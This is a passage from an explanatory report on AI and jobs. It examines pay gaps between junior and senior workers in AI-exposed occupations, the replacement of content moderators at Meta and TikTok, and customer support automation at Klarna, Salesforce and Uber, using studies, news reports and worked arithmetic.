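Azar and colleagues think pay fell because workers had fewer better offers elsewhere. People often get a raise by moving to another employer, and a firm that fears losing staff pays more to keep them. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the yearly rate of moves from one job to another dropped by 2.8 percentage points, or 29%. But moves became rarer at every rank, so this alone doesn't explain why juniors' pay fell most.

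The study accounts for changes in who is hired better than most. Adjusting for new workers' sex, race, education and experience shrank the estimate by only about 6%. The economists also compared occupations within the same firm and year, which removed the effect of anything that affected the whole firm, such as a hiring boom in 2021. But the size of the effect depends heavily on technical choices. In the official data, the average fall since 2023 is 4.6% with their preferred weights and about 1.3% without the weights that make exposed and less exposed occupations more alike. The starting salaries are mostly Revelio Labs estimates rather than recorded pay, although advertised pay alone gives a similar result.

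In the Stanford payroll study, which records actual salaries, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends by age or by exposure to AI. They concluded that firms have adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than by paying them less. To check whether changes in staffing had distorted the averages, they also looked separately at people who stayed at the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs for both older and younger workers. Among new hires, exposure made no obvious difference to young workers' starting pay, but older recruits in exposed jobs received modestly larger increases than older recruits elsewhere. This last finding is the closest the payroll data come to supporting the theory that AI raises senior pay relative to junior pay.

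The two studies have different findings on beginners' starting pay, perhaps partly because they define beginners differently. Azar and colleagues define juniors by the rank of the job, and they find the largest fall in junior starting pay among people over 40, who are not in the Stanford study's youngest group. A 45-year-old who loses a good office job and takes a lower-ranked one could pull down junior pay even if nothing changes for graduates.

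Software developers are an exception in the payroll data, and the pay of younger developers relative to older ones moved in the opposite direction from the advertised figures. After ChatGPT appeared, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for their older colleagues, although the difference has since narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may mainly have stopped hiring lower-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of the young developers who remain.

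Base salary also leaves out bonuses, shares and overtime. Shares can be a large part of senior staff's income at large technology firms, and if these firms have rewarded senior engineers mainly with shares, the payroll data would not show it. Salaries also change slowly, because employers rarely cut them and often set them once a year. So a firm that wants to spend less on juniors can do so sooner by leaving posts empty.

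### The premium for AI skills

Some of the highest pay offers in technology go to people with scarce AI skills, and many of those people are young. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted a recruiter who said some new computer science graduates were receiving offers of more than $300,000 a year from start-ups. That is well above the advertised median for senior developers. A premium for AI skills is therefore separate from a premium for seniority, though the same person can receive both.

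Estimates of the AI premium vary widely. *The AI wage premium hit 62%* (Smith, 2026) reports the consultancy PwC's figure, which measures what employers offer for jobs that ask for AI skills by name. It also cites a finding by the investment firm Apollo, which looked at everyone in the affected occupations and found that real wages grew about 6.7% more slowly in jobs where people use AI.

Azar and colleagues found that workers who listed generative AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than others hired for the same occupation by the same firm in the same city. In the same data, starting pay fell in the groups where such skills became more common, so a worker can gain from learning to use the tools even if pay in the occupation falls.

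The extra pay engineers get for specialising in AI also rises with rank, so it is easy to confuse with extra pay for seniority. NASPP's *AI Reshaping How Companies Pay* compares the total pay in 2025 of engineers who specialise in AI with that of other engineers at the same level.

| Level | Premium for AI-focused engineers |
|---|---|
| Entry | 6.2% |
| Engineer | 11.9% |
| Senior | 14.2% |
| Staff (above senior) | 18.7% |

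A year earlier the entry-level premium was around 11%, so it has roughly halved. Suppose that nobody worked on AI in 2022 and that 40% of both senior and entry-level engineers do now. Average senior pay would rise by 5.7% and average entry-level pay by 2.5%, raising the ratio between them by about 3%. That would account for more than half of the widening of the senior-junior gap in developers' advertised pay, even though employers had not changed what they pay for experience itself.

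Most estimates of the pay premium for AI skills compare people who have those skills with people who don't, and the first group may be more able in other ways. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) avoids this problem with an experiment in which recruiters judged CVs that differed at random in the AI skills they listed. For software engineering jobs, candidates with an online certificate in AI had the best chance of an interview, up to 72%. This suggests that employers value the skill itself, though the result concerns interviews rather than pay.

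Over time, AI skills may become too common to earn a premium, and evidence from China suggests the same could happen to skills in general. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that AI helps people with little education do tasks that used to require more education, which lowers highly skilled workers' wages as more people compete for the same work. This matches the lower return to education in the American data, but it isn't direct evidence about the return to experience.

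### Where tomorrow's senior workers come from

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models what happens when machines take over the work that beginners do while they learn. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice picks up tacit knowledge by working beside an expert, and in the next period is as skilled as that expert was.

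Novices would pay to learn from the best experts, since it raises their later income. But they have no savings and cannot borrow, because no lender can repossess what they learn. Instead they accept low wages in return for training. Once a machine does their work better, the best experts have less use for novices, who move to weaker experts or to jobs that teach them less. Output rises immediately, since machines do the routine work and more experts can produce. But the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been, and growth can slow. Ide shows that this can happen even if the number of entry-level jobs does not fall, because the next generation's skill depends on whom beginners learn from.

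AI can also have the opposite effect. If it saves experts time, each may be able to run more projects and take on more novices in total, which would spread the best practices faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, though nobody has yet tracked which mentors displaced graduates end up with.

One start-up founder whom Yu and Moon interviewed in South Korea had dismissed many of the firm's junior engineers, and asked what a junior could do better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70). That comparison counts only what the junior produces today and leaves out what the junior could do once trained. The founder may have little reason to count that, since a trained engineer can leave for a competitor. One senior engineer in the study, however, said that juniors' work and learning were about the same as before.

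A shortage of experts should eventually raise their pay, but the shortage would take a long time to develop. Suppose an occupation hires 100 beginners a year, and each becomes senior after ten years and then works for another 30. It would have 3,000 senior workers. If hiring falls to 80 a year starting in 2023, the number of seniors does not change until 2033, when the first smaller group becomes senior. By the end of 2037 there are 2,900, or 3% fewer, and the full 20% reduction takes until the 2060s. People with five years' experience become scarcer from 2028.

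The rise in senior developers' advertised pay since 2022 must reflect demand for existing experienced developers, or changes in which jobs employers advertise, because recent cuts in junior hiring cannot yet have caused a shortage of senior developers. By the 2030s, AI may also be doing more of what senior workers do now. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that mid-career jobs suit reinforcement learning better than either the most junior or the most senior ones, even within broad groups of occupations. If models learn that work before the smaller groups of recruits reach it, firms will need fewer experienced people just as fewer become available, so their pay may not rise.

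## Is AI replacing content moderators?

Meta and TikTok have handed much of their content review to AI and are cutting moderators' jobs. This is more direct evidence of displacement than economists have for junior developers, because both companies say AI now makes decisions that people used to make. But TikTok is also moving work to outside contractors, and Meta loosened its rules before it automated most of its reviews. Nobody publishes a full count of moderators, so the number of jobs lost to AI is unknown.

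### How a platform checks a post

Large platforms use machines to check every post and people to check a small minority. The machines first turn each uploaded file into a short code, called a hash, and compare it with the codes of files already known to be illegal. An X executive told British MPs in March 2026 that the company does this constantly with databases of known child abuse material (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, transcript of *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). Hash matching finds only copies of known material, and it can miss copies that have been edited. Meta's Rebecca Stimson told the same hearing that the company could not find every copy of a fake video of one of the MPs, because people alter it.

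A classifier then looks for new violations. It is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. The platform sets thresholds for this score. It might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.60 and 0.95 for human review, and leave the rest up. Lowering the threshold for automatic removal leaves fewer posts to review but removes more posts that break no rules.

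Until recently, people did almost all the reviewing. Now a large language model can read a post and the platform's written policy, then decide whether the post breaks it. Language models should handle satire and changing slang better than classifiers, which struggle with both. In principle, a platform can also change a rule by editing the policy, without first collecting thousands of new examples.

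People review posts that automated systems can't classify with confidence, as well as some of the posts that users report. Popular posts may get a further check. TikTok moderates a video again when its views pass certain thresholds, and refers some of these videos to a person. Users can also appeal when a platform removes their posts.

The table follows a million posts through an invented platform in one day.

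| Stage | Result | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Removed | 1,000 |
| Classifier score above 0.95 | Removed | 9,000 |
| Classifier score from 0.60 to 0.95 | Sent for review | 8,000 |
| Lower score, but a user reports the post | Sent for review | 2,000 |
| Everything else | Stays up | 980,000 |

Only 10,000 posts, or 1%, need a review. If 60% of them break the rules, the platform removes 16,000 posts in total.

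### From 50 reviews in 100 to 90

If machines go from deciding 50 of every 100 reviews to deciding 90, the number left for people drops from 50 to 10, a fall of 80%. Companies usually publish the share of removals that machines make, and on the invented platform that figure changes much less.

| Share of reviews that a language model decides | Human reviews a day | Automated share of removals |
|---|---|---|
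| 0% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 81% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 96% |

If AI takes over 80% of reviews, the number of moderators need not fall by 80%, because AI usually takes the easy cases. Suppose moderators do 5,000 reviews, of which 4,000 take 30 seconds each and 1,000 take two minutes each. Each group takes about 33 hours. If AI takes all the easy cases, moderators do 80% fewer reviews, but their hours fall by only half. The platform also needs people to check the AI's decisions, and it may send more posts for review once each review costs less.

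### Meta's switch to language models

AI does some work on Facebook that nobody was doing. In March 2020 Facebook warned that it was short of moderators and that no person would see some of the posts users reported. Three years later it still wasn't fully reviewing users' reports, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). A language model that handles reports people would have ignored doesn't take work from moderators.

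By 2025 Meta said that language models outperformed people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It promised to deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods.

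In Meta's early tests, AI systems did some new work, stopping 5,000 scam attempts a day that none of its review teams had caught. They also did work that moderators already did, finding twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

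In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models were handling half of the review requests at Meta that used to go to people, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the same report, dates the first half of the shift to 2025, before the March announcement.

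Hutchinson (2026) reports these figures as shares of review tasks, although the article's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents 90% as a share of staff. Only some kinds of content are due to reach 90%. If those make up 60% of all reviews and the rest stay at 50%, AI would decide 74% of reviews. Human reviews would fall by 48%, rather than the 80% it would be if all content reached 90%, and jobs would probably fall by less than 48%.

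Contractors are losing work first, because Meta can let their contracts expire. Sources told the *Financial Times* that the main motive was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, and that the change would save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied this and said the purpose was to improve quality.

In November, Meta employees described the results to the *Guardian*, and *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their accounts. Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee who tried to contact other teams found that Meta had disbanded them. The employees said the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

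People who talk to a newspaper about their employer are likely to be among the less satisfied, and they see only part of a large system. But their complaints match those of other insiders, who told the *Financial Times* five months earlier that models were hiding harmless posts and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Some teams also shrank for reasons other than automation. Meta's company-wide layoffs in May affected its integrity teams, which work against abuse of its platforms, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by APC, an international network of civil society groups.

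### What Meta's accuracy figures leave out

Meta told the *Guardian* that in its latest tests, the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content, and found 10% more real violations. At those rates, if human reviewers would catch 800 violating posts and make 100 mistakes, the AI would catch 880 and make 87. Doing better on both counts is a real improvement, because finding more violations usually means making more mistakes.

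Both figures are averages, and they could hide worse results in some languages. For example, if human reviewers in a test made 800 mistakes on English posts and 200 on posts in other languages, and the AI made 600 and 270, the AI would still match the 13% average reduction while making 35% more mistakes in the other languages. Meta hasn't published the figures by language, so nobody outside the company can check whether this is happening.

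Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it previously covered about 80 languages. A language model that makes many more mistakes in a language than in English may well still improve moderation if that language had no reviewers, but it could make moderation worse if the language had good human reviewers.

The AI's accuracy may also vary between rules. If it makes over 60% fewer mistakes than people on sexual solicitation but only 13% fewer overall, its advantage must be smaller than 13% on some other kinds of content, and it may do worse than people on some of them. The two results come from different tests, so this is only a reason to ask for results by rule.

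The comparison with human reviewers doesn't show how often AI or the reviewers make mistakes. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that users produced in a quarter. For 300 billion items, this would allow up to 300 million wrongful removals. Because the percentage is a share of all items, the share of removals that were wrong could be much higher. If Meta removed 1% of all items, for example, wrongly removing 0.1% of them would mean that one removal in ten was wrong.

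Appeals matter because a mistake does less harm if someone corrects it quickly. Meta's test figures cover the first decision, not how many people appeal, how long they wait or how often they win. Meta points out that users can appeal, but its employees told the *Guardian* that even someone who knows people at the company struggles to reach anyone who can help. APC is concerned that appeals in South Asia were already slow or inadequate when Meta had more staff.

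Meta has also trained its AI models partly on human decisions on appeal. If people decide fewer difficult cases, Meta will have fewer new examples for training and testing the models. The company has begun using AI to help estimate how much harmful content remains on its platforms, so if the estimates change in its next reports, part of the change may come from the new method.

### TikTok's cuts in London and Berlin

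TikTok told its London moderators on 22 August 2025 that their jobs were at risk. The cuts affected more than 400 posts, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). In a letter to MPs that November, the company said that AI, third parties and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective. It planned to concentrate the work in fewer offices worldwide.

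Alistair Law, TikTok's public policy director for northern Europe, told MPs in March 2026, after the company had completed the cuts, that some of the staff who left had been labelling content to train AI. He said technical development had overtaken that work. Others who left had trained teams to interpret TikTok's rules. He said the remaining specialists would concentrate on difficult cases and trends, and that moderators now saw 76% less of the most graphic violent or sexual material because automated systems caught it first.

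That 76% is the clearest evidence in TikTok's testimony that AI has taken over moderators' tasks. Many moderators may not miss these tasks. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, reports that doctors diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 140 former moderators at a single contractor.

The MPs complained in November that TikTok had given them no data showing that the change was safe. Law later said the company had shared some of its test results with Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. In April TikTok (2026) sent the committee figures on the videos it had removed worldwide.

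| Videos that TikTok removed | October to December 2024 | October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
| Share removed before any user reported them | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Share removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Share removed before anyone watched them | 80.1% | 93.0% |

TikTok became faster at removing the videos it finds. But the table leaves out harmful videos TikTok never found and innocent ones it removed by mistake. The London redundancies were completed only at the end of 2025, so the figures also provide little evidence about moderation after those people left.

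TikTok announced the cuts a week before its London moderators were due to vote on forming a union. Foxglove, the legal campaign group supporting the moderators, calls the cuts "obvious, blatant and unlawful union-busting" in *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*. It cites internal documents from May 2025 in which TikTok planned to keep human moderation in London until at least the end of the year, because some categories needed human judgment. Foxglove also says that TikTok promised in June to hire hundreds more moderators. But in the press release Foxglove quotes, TikTok promised more than 500 jobs across its UK workforce, not specifically in moderation.

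Former moderators took the dispute to an employment tribunal in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026). A second claim concerns 11 quality analysts, all union members, whom TikTok made redundant in December. Union members had applied to join a new team and failed, while non-members succeeded, according to Workplace Journal's *TikTok hit with second lawsuit over union member redundancies* (2026).

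TikTok planned to cut 150 people from its trust and safety department in Berlin and 15 who worked on live broadcasts, out of about 400 employees in the city. AI or outside contractors would do their work, according to *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025) by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on work. The trade union Verdi organised strikes from July 2025. Lomax (2025) reported in *Germany’s TikTok moderators laid off for AI demand compensation* that by September, workers on a four-day strike were demanding three years' pay as severance.

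TikTok's Berlin moderators lost their jobs despite the strikes. An arbitration committee set severance at a minimum of €17,000, with more for workers with long service, children or a disability, according to Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*. The union Verdi failed to win a collective agreement and ended its campaign.

### Why nobody can count the lost jobs

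The Berlin moderators were unusual in working for the platform itself, so there is a public record of the cut. Meta pays companies such as Accenture to supply many of its reviewers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that Meta uses thousands of contract workers around the world and did not say in March how many it would stop using. If Meta doesn't renew a contract, its own headcount stays the same. The contractor may dismiss people and cite the loss of a client, or move them to another client without announcing anything. Tallies of layoffs that companies blame on AI would miss either outcome.

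These losses are difficult to interpret, as Ireland and Kenya show. More than a thousand people in Dublin faced losing Meta-related work in 2026, 720 of them at a contractor that does both moderation and AI training, according to RMIT. In Kenya, more than 1,000 data labellers lost their jobs after Meta ended a large contract in February. Labelling data for AI is a different job from deciding which posts to remove, so the Kenyan jobs don't belong in a count of moderators replaced by AI.

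Moderation contracts can also end for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2023 the outsourcing company Sama, whose Nairobi staff moderated Facebook posts, gave up the work and dismissed about 260 moderators. Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel, where people continued to do it.

Government statistics are little help in answering this question. The US list of occupations has no category for content moderators, so surveys may record them as clerks, customer service staff or something else. Researchers therefore can't give moderators their own AI exposure score or follow them in payroll records as they do software developers. Moderators who work for contractors are also counted in the contractor's industry, not in social media. US data would also miss moderators in Dublin and Nairobi.

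The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers the best chance of counting moderators. It requires the largest platforms to report twice a year how many people moderate content in each official EU language and how the platforms use automation. These counts can include contractors' staff. In the first reports, in autumn 2023, TikTok listed 6,125 moderators for the EU and X listed 2,294. According to the European Commission, X's next report, in March 2024, listed almost 20% fewer moderators, who covered seven EU languages, down from 11.

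X dismantled much of its safety operation after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, so its falling numbers alone are not evidence of automation. Later reports are also hard to compare with the first ones, because each platform initially used its own definitions and the Commission's common format applies only to data from July 2025 onwards. A reviewer who works in two languages may be counted under both. The reports' category of automated decisions includes those made by older matching methods as well as by language models, so a rise in it doesn't show which technology is responsible.

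TikTok's own worldwide figures show rapid growth in the automated share of removals. In October 2024, the company said that automated technology removed 80% of violating content (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). In the second quarter of 2026, it removed 188 million videos, more than 97% of them using automated detection (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). If the 80% applied to the last quarter of 2024, removals that did not come from automation fell by more than 80%, from about 31 million in that quarter to fewer than 6 million in the second quarter of 2026. The invented platform's human reviews fall by a similar proportion when AI's share of reviews rises from half to nine in ten.

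Moderators' work could have fallen by more or less than the two percentages indicate. The percentages may not use the same definition, since a person might confirm a removal that software first detected. Removal figures also exclude the time moderators spend on posts they decide to leave up.

### Looser rules, cheaper places and unions

Meta relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender in January 2025 and refocused its automated systems on the most serious violations. It also decided to end its fact-checking programme in the United States, as Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reported. If fewer posts break the rules, fewer need review by either people or software.

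It is hard to separate the effect of looser rules from that of AI. Suppose looser rules cut the number of reviews from 100 to 70, and AI then does half of the rest, leaving people with 35. The rules removed 30 reviews from people's work and AI removed 35. If AI had come first, it would have removed 50 and the rules 15. Neither split is more correct. But looser rules can't explain the growth in AI's share of the remaining reviews, so they are unlikely to be the main reason people now do less of the work at Meta.

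Changes to guidelines explain even less at TikTok. Law told MPs that the company's guidelines had not changed much, and its removals rose by 15% in a year.

Moving work to cheaper countries is a stronger rival explanation for TikTok's cuts. TikTok said its plan involved third parties as well as AI. Agency workers in other countries were to replace some of the 400 London workers, according to a Sky News report carried by Channel 103, a Jersey radio station. The Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, named Kenya and the Philippines as likely locations. In July 2026 TikTok announced 300 more job cuts in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, and RMIT reports that it again referred to both new technology and "business partnerships".

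TikTok has not said how many of the lost jobs went to AI and how many to contractors. The numbers of jobs cut in London, Berlin and Dublin are therefore upper limits on how many AI replaced there. AI may also have made the moves easier, since reviewing fewer, harder cases takes fewer offices.

The union dispute could explain the timing of TikTok's London cuts and perhaps its choice of whom to dismiss, which is the subject of the tribunal claims. It doesn't explain the wider programme of cuts. TikTok was already planning to cut its British moderation teams in October 2024, ten months before the ballot, and it announced the Berlin cuts before it told its London moderators about theirs. It has also reduced its moderation team in Singapore several times.

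## Is AI replacing customer support workers?

At some companies AI now answers a large share of customers' questions, and the software company Salesforce has cut about 4,000 support jobs. Losses across the industry are smaller than these cases suggest, with global call centre employment about 5% below its 2023 peak. Most service managers say they have not cut staff because of AI. Support is easier to study than content moderation because US statistics list customer service representatives as an occupation and researchers can follow them in payroll records.

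### Advising the agent or answering the customer

Some support software drafts replies for a human agent, who can use, edit or ignore them. Other software answers the customer directly and passes on only the queries it cannot deal with.

AI that advises support agents makes them faster, but every conversation still needs a person. If agents resolve 15% more queries an hour and the number of queries stays the same, a company needs about 13% fewer hours of work. Software that answers customers itself doesn't need a person in the conversation, so it can remove far more work.

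### From queries resolved to jobs lost

Companies that use answering software often publish the share of queries it resolves. This differs from the share of jobs that AI has replaced, because some queries take agents longer than others. For example, a hypothetical company receives 100,000 queries a month. Of these, 70,000 are easy, such as a question about a delivery date, and take an agent 6 minutes each. The other 30,000 are hard, such as a disputed payment, and take 22 minutes each. Together they take 18,000 hours. If each agent spends 120 hours a month on queries, the company needs 150 agents.

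The company then installs software that resolves 60% of queries.

| Assumption | Hours of human work a month | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18,000 | 150 |
| AI resolves 60% of queries, and all queries take equally long | 7,200 | 60 |
| AI resolves 60% of queries, all of them easy | 12,000 | 100 |
| As above, and a tenth of those customers come back and need 10 minutes with an agent | 13,000 | 108 |
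| As above, and the number of queries rises by 20% | 15,600 | 130 |

Applying the 60% directly to staff would predict 90 lost jobs. In the last row the company loses 20.

Most of the difference arises because the remaining queries take agents longer. As in content moderation, AI takes the easy cases first, and the 60% of queries it resolves took up only a third of agents' hours. Some customers also return because the answer was wrong or incomplete. Companies may count a query as resolved when the customer leaves the chat without asking for a person, even if the customer gave up. Finally, a free chat that answers at once, at any hour, attracts questions that customers would not have asked if they had to wait on hold, so answering them does not replace agents' work.

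By the same arithmetic, a small increase in the share of queries that software resolves can eliminate many jobs. If the software in the third row also learned to resolve a third of the hard queries, its share of all queries would rise only from 60% to 70%, but the number of agents would fall from 100 to 69. Those ten percentage points would eliminate 31 jobs, compared with 50 for the first 60.

### A study of 5,172 support agents

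The early evidence is about software that advises support agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a large US company that sells business software to small firms. Its agents answer technical questions by chat, and a typical conversation lasts 40 minutes. About 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, and many worked for subcontractors. The figures below come from a 2024 revision of the paper, which covers 3 million chats.

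The tool used GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. Its developer trained it further on the company's past conversations and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. During a chat, it suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and only the agent could see them.

The company introduced the tool mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the training sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of users, so agents in the same team received the tool at different times. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison between agents with the tool and agents who did not yet have it. In all, 1,636 agents got access.

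Managers chose which agents got the tool first, and those agents were already better, resolving 2.0 queries an hour compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Without adjusting for this, the tool seemed to raise output by 24%. When the economists compared each agent with their own earlier record and adjusted for time in the job, the gain was 15%, or 0.3 extra queries an hour. In an earlier pilot, the company gave the tool to about 25 randomly chosen agents, and the results were similar. But the economists had no record of which agents were in the control group, so they compared those 25 with everyone else.

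Agents mostly became faster. They spent 3.7 fewer minutes on each chat and could handle more chats at once. The share of queries they resolved rose slightly from 82%, though the increase could be due to chance, and customers were about as satisfied as before.

The gains went to the less skilled and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more queries an hour, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with more than a year in the job gained nothing either. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

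The economists think the software passed on the best agents' methods. Some of the learning seems to have lasted. When the system failed for a few hours, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they did before they had it. However, failures were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

The study has no data on hiring or pay. Its economists warned that a firm could respond by hiring more novices or by developing AI that replaces agents altogether. A firm that wanted fewer agents would hardly need to dismiss anyone, because industry estimates cited in the study put call-centre turnover at 60% a year, or about 5% a month. At that rate, a company could cut its workforce by 13% in less than three months by not replacing people who leave.

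### What happened to young support workers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research report on their joint dashboard of US payroll data that the number of customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30 has declined noticeably since November 2022, while every older group has grown. These data suggest that employers want fewer novices, although they might be expected to want more if AI helps novices most.

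Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the fifth of the payroll sample most exposed to AI, after chief executives, a category that includes many heads of small organisations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list customer service representatives among the occupations where people most often hand whole tasks to Claude, based on usage data from September 2025 to April 2026. Those data include software that companies have built on Claude, so they should cover some of the tools that answer customers directly.

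That change in the tools is one likely reason for the puzzle. In 2020, good suggestions let a novice answer more easy questions. By 2026, software could answer many of those questions alone, and the hard ones left needed someone who already knew the product.

Location could also explain part of it. The productivity study covered mostly Filipino agents, while the payroll data cover American ones. The tool improved agents' written English, especially outside the United States. If AI makes Filipino agents a closer match for American ones, companies have more reason to move the work abroad. Young Americans would then lose jobs partly because of AI, although people abroad would still do the work.

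The two studies also classify workers differently, one by time in the job and the other by age. In an occupation with such high turnover, many 45-year-olds are in their first months on the job, but the payroll data group them with experienced workers. The general slowdown in hiring could also account for part of the fall.

Support work fits poorly with the usual explanation for the payroll pattern, which is that AI supplies textbook knowledge but not the judgment that comes with practice. In the productivity study, AI seemed to spread the habits that good agents had learned through practice. That should make long experience less valuable, yet employment of older support workers has grown.

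### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim about AI in support. In February 2024 it said that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to the company's profit that year.

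Klarna's figure of 700 agents was an estimate of the labour that the conversations would have needed, and the company did not say that it had dismissed 700 people. By that estimate, one agent would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month, or one every three minutes over 160 working hours. Klarna also said that customers had previously needed 11 minutes to resolve a problem, so its agents must have dealt with several chats at once, or many of the conversations were very simple. The agents in the productivity study started out handling about 2.4 chats an hour.

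Like Meta's moderators, most of Klarna's support agents worked for outsourcing companies, so the loss of their jobs would not appear in Klarna's headcount or in counts of announced layoffs.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers from home on flexible hours, and promised that a customer could always reach a person. It gave up the idea that AI could handle support almost alone, but it kept its AI assistant, and the recruitment began as a small pilot. Many reports nonetheless described the change as a reversal. In November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before.

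### Salesforce

Salesforce's cut was larger and better defined. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads" (quoted in Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*). He said AI agents were by then handling about half of customers' conversations.

Salesforce said that support cases had fallen, that it no longer filled every vacancy for support engineers, and that it had moved hundreds of people to other departments, such as sales. The loss of 4,000 support jobs still counts as displacement, but the company dismissed fewer than 4,000 people.

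Salesforce's support staff fell by 44%, close to the share of conversations that AI handles. If AI had taken mainly easy queries, the fall should have been smaller. Either AI also took difficult queries, the remaining staff work harder, or part of the cut had other causes. Salesforce sells the AI agents it uses, so it benefits when other companies believe the agents replace people.

### Uber

Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its customer service operations on 22 July 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026). It was the first time Uber had linked layoffs to AI. The company doesn't publish the size of these operations, so outsiders can't calculate how many jobs it cut.

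In the memo to staff, Megha Yethadka, who runs the operation, wrote that the department had made some progress with AI but had become too complex, and that Uber could not expand the technology while its processes were fragmented. On her account, Uber cut the jobs to prepare for AI, not because AI had already taken over the work. Uber also told remote staff in the department to move near an office, which some may have refused to do.

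Six weeks later, Uber announced that it would cut 10% of its workforce, about 3,700 of 36,600 people. Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026) notes that the company did not give AI as a reason this time. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wanted fewer layers of management and fewer teams in which a manager supervised only one or two people. Since Uber cut the same share of jobs across the company, the July cut may have had more to do with this reorganisation than its announcement suggested.

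Uber, Salesforce and Klarna did quite different things, although the trade publication CX Today groups them with others as examples of one trend towards restructuring around AI. Salesforce reduced its staff after AI had taken over half of the conversations, Klarna hired some people again when quality fell, and Uber cut jobs before its AI was ready to expand.

### What 275 service managers reported

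Well-known cases are weak evidence about ordinary companies. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Gartner of 275 managers responsible for customer service. Only 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI. These organisations had cut an average of 16.7% of their agents over the previous 18 months.

If the other 79% cut nobody because of AI, and all the organisations are about the same size, the average reduction is 0.21 × 16.7% = 3.5%. If the organisations that made cuts instead employed twice as many agents as the others, about 5.8% of jobs would have been lost.

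The true loss of jobs could be larger, because managers who stopped filling vacancies may not have counted this as cutting staff because of AI. 45% of managers reported a hiring freeze, while only 20% said they were using forced reductions. But 71% were moving agents into different roles within service, and more than half had hired specialists to support AI, so some of the reduction in agents is a change of job within the same department.

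About 7% of the managers had rehired people after earlier cuts, and another 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If all the organisations that rehired had made their cuts because of AI, a third of those that cut jobs because of AI have already brought some people back. Emily Potosky of Gartner concludes that companies are mostly using AI to reshape work and increase capacity.

Gartner also forecasts that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Even if the forecast is right, the jobs may not all return, because a company that cut 100 agents and then hired ten would count as having rehired. Gartner sells advice to the managers it surveys, and its warning against cutting too soon is part of that advice.

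### A falling world total

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had grown year on year in every quarter from 2009 until the most recent eight, when it fell each quarter, most steeply in the latest.

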